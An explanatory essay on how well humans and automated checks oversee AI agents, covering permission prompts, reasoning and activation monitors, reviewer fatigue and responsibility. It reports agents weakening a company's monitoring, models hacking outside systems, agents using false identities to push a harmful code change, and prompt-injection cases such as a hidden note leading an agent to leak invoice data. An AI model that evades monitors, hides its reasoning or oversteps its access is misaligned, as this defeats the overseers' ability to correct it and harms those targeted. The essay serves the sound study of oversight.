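Avoiding such penalties may not be enough, because OpenAI's Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The research measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by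 rewarding good results, could increase the model's control over what it writes. Both measures are indirect, since a model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so.

Similarly, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. His team at Anthropic now gives more attention to monitors that inspect a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. Such a monitor might detect an intention that never appears in the text, but activations are hard to interpret because researchers still lack a complete account of how these models work. Lindsey writes that the worry about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

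A company can combine sources, since each has gaps. Anthropic points out that a check on actions may stop a model that conceals its reasoning, while a monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a harmful plan behind innocent-looking actions. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring OpenAI applies to the agents it uses internally. Probes first examine activations, then a model reviews the agent's work. An investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people handle the response.

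An earlier version of OpenAI's monitor shows how far automation can reduce the human workload. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of these conversations came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging but a fairly easy standard, because both the employees and the monitor could have missed a well-hidden problem.

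That version reviewed conversations afterwards, so it could alert OpenAI's staff to a harmful action but not block it. OpenAI hoped that a faster monitor would eventually allow checks before an agent acts. The monitor also needs protection from the agents it watches. In October 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks. OpenAI didn't consider these incidents its most severe.

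## The case for making builders and deployers responsible

Permission prompts and automated checks both leave some decisions to a human reviewer, but the companies that build and deploy the agent have already settled much of what that reviewer can do. The builder decides what the trace shows and which actions pause the agent. The deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and whether reviewers get into trouble for refusing one. On the organisational view, these choices largely determine whether oversight works, so the companies that make them should be responsible for the result.

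An insurer might use an agent to assess claims for water damage and have an employee approve each payment. The agent misreads a repair estimate of $4,800 as $48,000. The employee sees a short summary with no link to the estimate, has 200 claims to clear that day, and approves the payment. The insurer could replace the employee with someone more careful, but that person would have the same kind of summary and the same workload.

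Builders tend to describe users as being in control of agents. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could stop it at any point. But Passi and Singh argue that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them what they need to intervene.

### How a reviewer can make a flawed system acceptable

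In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argued that promising human review can do harm by making a bad system easier to adopt. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and agencies and vendors can avoid accountability for the harm.

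Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a fraud-detection program. Critics point out that the program accuses many innocent people, and the agency replies that a caseworker will review every accusation. That reply may be enough to get the purchase approved. But if the caseworkers then accept nearly everything the program flags, their review does little to protect the people accused.

The second flaw Green identifies depends on the first. If caseworkers caught most of the false accusations, their review would be a good reason to accept an imperfect program. His argument therefore doesn't count against human review where someone has shown that it works. Green also wrote before AI agents were widely used, when most of the relevant experiments involved people who received a single prediction or recommendation.

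His remedy is to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The first step would also suit the insurer, which could test whether its employees notice misread estimates before relying on them to do so. The second is harder to apply to a private company, which doesn't normally need the public's approval to buy software.

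### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. She compared this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

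The insurer's approval log could have the same effect. It would correctly record the employee who approved the $48,000, but omit the manager who set the target of 200 claims and the designer who left the estimate out of the summary. Passi and Singh warn that as agents take on more of the work, people may remain formally accountable for outcomes while losing sight of how the agent reached them.

Elish's cases are individual accidents, so they can't show how often this happens. Her argument also doesn't imply that operators are never to blame. The employee would deserve some of the blame if the estimate had been one click away and there had been ten minutes to look at it.

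### Whether overseeing an agent wears down skill

If overseeing an agent gradually made people worse at it, better screens and lighter workloads would not solve the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this possibility in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include taking over in an emergency.

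Operators who only watch a process get little practice at running it, so a formerly experienced operator may respond to a breakdown like a beginner. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people couldn't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the process by hand, and that their successors would not get that training. The most reliable systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

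Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents. A person who delegates a task gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and working out why something failed. Reviewing the agent's work requires the same skills, so Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Beginners may be worse off than experts because they may never acquire these skills.

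They also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's reactions, including whether they approve the work. Tired reviewers may approve a plan because it reads well. If developers count that approval as a success, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would lead reviewers to check even less. This is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no case in which the whole loop has occurred.

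The clearest measurement of lost skill among the studies they cite comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors still performed some procedures without it, so the researchers could compare 795 unaided procedures from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

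The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The confidence interval was also wide, at roughly 2 to 11 percentage points. In addition, the study measured only how well doctors worked without AI. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone would probably also notice fewer of those that the AI misses, but the study didn't test this.

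Two other studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured something different from lost skill:

- Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a car navigation task and varied how much of it a computer did. When the computer failed, those who had left everything to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. This was a loss of awareness within a session. A driver who looks up from a phone may be slow to react without having forgotten how to drive.
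- Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for a later session in which the ChatGPT and unaided groups swapped conditions, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't establish that someone has become worse at critical thinking.

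Mitchell and colleagues also rely on programmers' own accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. These are useful descriptions of boredom but weak evidence of lasting decline. None of this evidence comes from the most direct test of the claim that oversight degrades the overseer, which would be to track people over several months as they oversee agents and measure whether they get worse at it.

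One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent acts and expects the person to authorise it. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. These points explain why an agent is harder to oversee than a search engine, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

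If the inference is right, it counts against the exceptions view as well as the approval view. An insurer that lets an automated check settle the easy claims will send its employees only the hard ones, so they will have little recent practice with ordinary claims. It would make sense for the insurer to guard against this before the evidence is complete by having employees assess a few claims unaided each week. That is a small burden compared with discovering in a crisis that nobody remembers how to do it.

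### What builders would have to provide

Builders usually try to remove friction, the pauses and extra steps that slow a user down. Passi and Singh want them to put some back where a person needs to think. The insurer's software could ask the employee for a rough estimate before showing the agent's figure. Someone who had just typed $5,000 would probably notice a proposal to pay $48,000. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, and also suggest asking at important moments what assumption an approval rests on. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

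A usable trace would let the employee click on the $48,000 and go to the estimate it came from. Passi and Singh recommend this kind of link because most users can already see a lot of information about an agent's steps but struggle to connect it to the result. They consider the agent's own explanation an inadequate substitute because it may be incomplete or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw log to find where they differ.

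Builders would also have to make an agent's operating limits easy to set and understand. A $10,000 payment ceiling would have caught the error if the employee's manager had known that the ceiling could be set and what would happen when the agent reached it. Passi and Singh therefore ask for both the controls and guidance on what each one does.

### What deployers would have to provide

The deployer's duties mostly concern the reviewer's working conditions. The overlapping recommendations of Passi and Singh and of Mitchell and colleagues would require the insurer to do the following.

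- Count oversight as part of the job. Someone who already has a full workload needs fewer other tasks before taking on the review of an agent's claims.
- Train reviewers to recognise the agent's typical errors and their own flagging attention, and have them regularly assess claims without the agent.
- Schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks. There is a precedent in aviation, where US rules limit the hours that flight crews can work.
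- Name the people who can halt the agent, revoke its access, order it to repeat a task or contest its result.
- Remove incentives to approve. A bonus for clearing claims quickly is a reason not to open the estimate.
- Decide in advance what counts as an incident and keep a record of each one. Passi and Singh would include results that an agent reached by an unsound method, even if the answer happened to be right.
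- Secure audit rights before adopting the agent. The contract should give the insurer access to the relevant logs, require the builder to keep them for a set period, and allow an independent assessment after a failure.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend testing the reviewers with planted errors. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An insurer could plant a misread estimate every few hundred claims and give reviewers who miss it a break or more training.

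Measuring reviewers has drawbacks, however. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could later use the results to judge employees' performance. People also adjust to whatever their employer measures. If the insurer treats very short reviews as a warning sign, employees may leave a claim open while they answer email.

Users who oversee their own agents also have an interest in approving the work. Their employer could ask a second person to review important changes, but would then lose some of the time the agent saved.

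Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for experiments that test them with agents. Planted errors and unaided practice are good measures to test first because they would also provide evidence on whether reviewers' skills are declining.

### What six US companies have promised

Six large US companies accepted part of this programme, at least on paper, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports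 and see that the company fixes any problems. The controls should cover models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, a risk that grows when a model works as an agent.

The accord had no dates until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

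The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. Their task is also unclear. In September, they were to assess whether a company's controls work, but according to the December statement they will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. The reported terms do not specify what standard the auditors should apply, how much they may inspect or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

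Auditors have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, argues that a credible market would protect the public and keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work in the business that would gain from such rules, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor still has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one.

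Green's criticism of human reviewers could apply to auditors as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A favourable audit might reassure the insurer's customers much as the promise of a caseworker reassured the benefits agency's critics. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes the related point that an audit only produces information, which someone else then has to act on. Its value depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. The methods are a problem of their own, since AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

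The accord also covers only the builders' side of the organisational view. Its signatories develop AI models or supply the technology behind them. An auditor could find OpenAI's controls in good order while an insurer using OpenAI's model still gives each employee 200 claims a day to review.

### Whether anyone would be in charge

Sharing responsibility among several organisations can leave nobody responsible. After the $48,000 payment, the builder might blame the insurer's settings, the insurer might blame the model, and the employee might point out that they had followed the procedure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

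Passi and Singh partly answer this by demanding that deployers name who can halt the agent and who can inspect its trace. Even when many people share the work of preventing a failure, one of them can have the power to stop a run. But a named person without real authority would be another moral crumple zone. A reasonable test is whether that person can halt the agent without first asking someone whose bonus depends on keeping it running.

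Naming people works less well across company boundaries. If the builder refuses to release its logs, nobody at the insurer can order it to. Passi and Singh want deployers to settle this in the contract, which is realistic for a large bank or a government department. A small insurer buying from one of a few AI companies will probably have to accept the standard terms unless the law gives it a right to the logs.

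### Cost and speed

Organisations are also under pressure and may be no more careful than a hurried employee. Passi and Singh acknowledge that the market often rewards agents that finish a task smoothly over agents whose work is easy to inspect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, people inside OpenAI noticed the danger but lacked the authority to make the company act. Hiring an internal safety team, as the accord envisages, would not be enough to prevent a repeat.

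This reply is strongest against voluntary commitments. Cutting the insurer's workload from 200 claims per employee to 50 would require four times as many reviewers. The insurer might accept that cost to avoid losing its own money on errors such as paying $48,000 for $4,800 of damage. It has much less reason to pay for careful review of claims that the agent wrongly rejects, since the customer bears that loss and may never discover the mistake. Legal duties and liability matter most when a company saves money on oversight and someone else bears the losses from its errors.

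## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

If the approval view is right, reviewers will refuse most harmful requests, at least when the agent asks only about consequential actions. Supporters of the exceptions view expect reviewers to miss many harmful requests and to get worse as prompts accumulate, but their approach still depends on people judging the escalated cases well. On the organisational view, the same reviewer will do well or badly depending on what the builder shows in the prompt and how much time the deployer allows.

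### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic ran the largest of the recent experiments and published it in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

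The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
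| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people were worse at catching the commands that the automated check missed. Adding every tester's refusals to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the idea that repeated prompts wear down attention, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved roughly five dangerous commands out of six.

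### Doubts about the comparison

Testers lose nothing by approving a command that would wipe a disk in a test environment. Programmers working on their own code have more reason to read the approval prompt, so 13.6% may well understate what they would catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual, but probably not as careful as they would be if they could lose a week's work.

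Anthropic paid for the study, sells the product that performed best, and published the result in a product announcement, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that false-alarm rate, the catch rate means little, because a reviewer who refused 13.6% of requests at random would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones without reading any of them. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they refused the dangerous command four or five times as often as an ordinary one, which suggests they could tell the two apart, but only weakly.

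The closest figure for auto mode is the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's March tests, which used an earlier version on different work. Even so, a rate that low makes it unlikely that auto mode reached 89% by blocking nearly everything.

The 89% also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave an earlier version of auto mode deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which an action the user had authorised was similar to one they hadn't. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). Some of the missed actions were of a kind that auto mode never sends to its classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it should check.

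A command's text can also hide its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which normally clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so in another project it could delete the source code. They tested six existing approval systems, including auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, on tasks with harm hidden in this way. Under every system, at least 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The figure was 7.8% with their own approver, which runs each command in an isolated environment and examines the effects before accepting them.

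People would not necessarily have done better. A reviewer who sees only the command "make clean" is no better able to judge it than auto mode is. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its experiment suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers.

### The 97% approval rate

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, but the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests they catch. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include ten harmful requests. One reviewer reads every prompt and refuses all ten, plus another 20 because she would rather do the work differently. A second reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random has the same 97% approval rate but probably catches none of the ten.

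Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, according to Anthropic, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does. A programmer might reject a sound plan because they prefer a different library, or as a way to ask for a change, while a command that runs the tests leaves little room for opinion. The gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for commands could arise because people read plans and skim commands, or because they read both and find that most commands are fine. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need commands with a known right answer, and the results from planted commands suggest that people skim.

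Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm began at about the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

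These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose each mode led to 63 serious incidents over the same amount of work. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and give more grounds for suspicion, the auto mode rate would be only 2.4%, even though both modes caused the same number of incidents.

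Users also choose their mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally do their riskiest work under manual approval. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

### Short sessions and plain words

People can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny every action of a simulated assistant over one scripted day. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so the false-alarm rate is known here, at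 about 6%.

Several conditions made the task easier for these reviewers. The prompts described each action in everyday English, and the study took only about 11 minutes. Nearly two in five actions overstepped, so a suspicious reviewer was often right. Some of the remaining misses may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 reviewers let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested step that many people would welcome. Excluding that call, reviewers refused about 68% of the actions that overstepped.

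Yan's second group is relevant to the exceptions view. A model settled eight of the actions by itself and escalated ten to the 44 people in this group, including all seven that overstepped. The people still approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The difference may well be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

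A third group of 35 people set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask first, and then approved 66.8% of the overreach it asked about. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other groups' results, because these participants saw only the actions that their rules required the assistant to ask about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach they are stopping.

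People notice even less when they are using an agent to get something done and nobody has asked them to review it. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks with secretly compromised agents. In one task, a recruitment assistant ranked candidates after reading a CV that contained hidden instructions. Among people who got a single warning at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual. The rate was 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical professionals did no better than other participants.

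Many participants concentrated so hard on the task that they had no attention left for the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that attention narrowed in a similar way among people overseeing agents that operated a graphical interface.

### A clearer display and more confidence

If reviewers miss errors because the trace is hard to read, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 technology company employees. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

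In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. This happened to six people, three of whom noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants used each summary on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, since an agent can still misread a page on the right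 website.

For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and had 12 new participants each judge four finished answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The entire gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. When they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

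The extra confidence may have arisen because the checklist followed the agent's own account of its work. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the new display put a green tick beside that requirement. A reviewer who trusted the ticks could feel thorough while repeating the agent's mistake.

### A permitted action that completes a forbidden workflow

Sometimes the approval prompt leaves out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent could act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

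*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that are dangerous because of what happened several steps earlier. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

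Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient. Sending this file is forbidden only because of what the agent put in it earlier. A reviewer can see that only by remembering the original restriction and tracing the file back to its source.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Twenty people used each of four prompts.

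| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

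The organised prompt quoted the user's restriction and named the file and recipient. Text just above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt didn't label this a violation, but it highlighted the steps behind the statement so the reviewer could check them.

The main comparison is between the last two prompts, which contained the same facts. After statistical adjustment, organising the facts cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so organisation may help a great deal or not at all. Most of the fall from 55.0% to 24.2% came from showing people more evidence. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

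The organised prompt did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps: participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

Unlike the checklist in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, this prompt relied on an independent record of what the agent had done, not on the agent's own account. That could be why it looks more promising, although the two studies differ in many other ways. The result also assumes a correct record. In a separate test without people, the monitor that produces the record correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations and marked six more as having too little evidence to decide. It missed the other seven, so a reviewer would get no warning about those.

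These results favour the organisational view, since similar people made better decisions when the prompt gave them more information. But reviewers with better prompts also refused more harmless requests, which matters when harmful ones are rare. If five of 1,000 requests were harmful, then at the rates in the table, a reviewer with the short description would catch about two of the five and wrongly refuse 83 harmless requests. With the organised prompt, the reviewer would catch about four and wrongly refuse 141. Whether one or two extra catches justify 58 more wrong refusals depends on how much damage a harmful request would do. The calculation also assumes that people stay equally alert when almost every request is harmless, and Anthropic's testers give reason to doubt that.

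### A maintainer who refused

People do sometimes stop a persistent agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions targeting real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, rejected it.

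Unlike a paid tester, the maintainer was responsible for a real project, and the proposal came from a stranger instead of an assistant they had asked for help. The maintainer also wasn't overseeing the agent. AISI's own staff discovered the activity on 28 July, about three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Nobody had set up monitoring to follow the exercise as it ran.

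A single refusal doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody knows how many maintainers would have accepted the same change. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance", with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It tightened its internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

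### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would follow people who already rely on agents at work, such as programmers and insurance staff, for two months on their own projects. They would agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing when they would come. About once a week, the software would present a harmful request and silently block it, whatever the person answered. For someone who sees dozens of requests a day, about one in several hundred would be harmful.

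Each harmful request would need a "safe twin" with the same wording and command, but with a harmless tool behind it. Wu and colleagues used such twins to test automated checks. A reviewer who refuses both requests is being cautious but hasn't spotted the danger. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell the twins apart, so the pairs would also measure how much a more informative prompt helps.

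The researchers would randomly assign people to one of four arrangements: approving every action, approving only consequential ones, relying on an automated check alone, or handling the cases that a check escalates. In each arrangement with a reviewer, half the participants would see an ordinary prompt and half one organised around consequences. With 600 participants and eight weeks of tests, the study would collect 4,800 responses to harmful requests and as many to their twins. That should be enough to detect differences of about ten percentage points between the arrangements. A team that doesn't sell agents should run the study and publish its analysis plan beforehand.

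The approval view would gain the most support if people who saw only consequential requests still caught most of the harmful ones in the eighth week. The exceptions view depends on whether a check backed by human reviewers works better than the same check alone. In Anthropic's counts, it worked only slightly better. If the choice of prompt made more difference than the number of requests, companies would do better to redesign the prompt than to tell reviewers to concentrate.

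## How often to ask a person, and at which step

A reviewer's attention is limited. With Hossain and colleagues' organised prompt, the median time per request was 33 seconds. At that rate, one person could answer about 109 requests an hour without a break. Asking about a harmless action uses time and concentration that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous action. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide how many questions it should ask and at which steps.

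### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines two automated checks on the same coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day to a person and one that escalates five hundred. The reviewer who gets five requests still reads every one, but the reviewer who gets five hundred may be clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth, so the second check may be less safe than it looks.

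To model this, Turan has the check give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. An action that scores below a chosen threshold runs automatically, and any other action goes to a person. Misses cost far more than false alarms:

| Correct treatment of the action | Cost of running it automatically | Cost of asking a person |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | 0 | 1 |
| Ask first | 5 | 0 |
| Block it | 50 | 1 |

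Turan chose these penalties rather than measuring them, and they favor caution, since one catastrophe counts as much as 50 unnecessary questions. The test set had 125 possible actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. The policy with the lowest total penalty on this set was to escalate almost everything, because the check could avoid misses only by flagging nearly every safe action too.

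That result depends on a reviewer who never tires. Turan therefore added a formula for reliability, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. Here l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 50% at 50 reviews and 20% at 65. From then on, the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

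A check that escalates too little lets dangerous actions run without review, and one that escalates too much tires the reviewer, who then misses more of them. Suppose 20 dangerous requests are waiting while the reviewer's reliability is falling. Adding one harmless request ahead of them moves each back a place and lowers the chance of catching it by 2 percentage points, so the reviewer will miss 0.4 more dangerous actions on average. Asking the reviewer about another action is therefore worthwhile only if that action has at least a 40% chance of being dangerous.

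In the simulation with a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions went ahead when the check escalated 64% of all actions. Even then, 42% of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 57% when the check escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, and the two figures fell to 22% and 39%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity therefore helped more than finding the best threshold, which is a point in favour of the breaks and lighter workloads that supporters of the organisational view recommend.

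However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve and measured no human reviewers. The finding that too many questions do harm follows largely from the assumption that a reviewer becomes less reliable with each question. Anthropic's paid testers did get worse over a session, but they missed most dangerous commands even near the start, while the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. The formula also does not account for recovery after a break.

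The best rate for a real company would probably be much lower than 64%, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, while nearly all requests in ordinary work are harmless. A company could find its own rate by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch fewer of them as the number of prompts rises.

### Disagreement about what is risky

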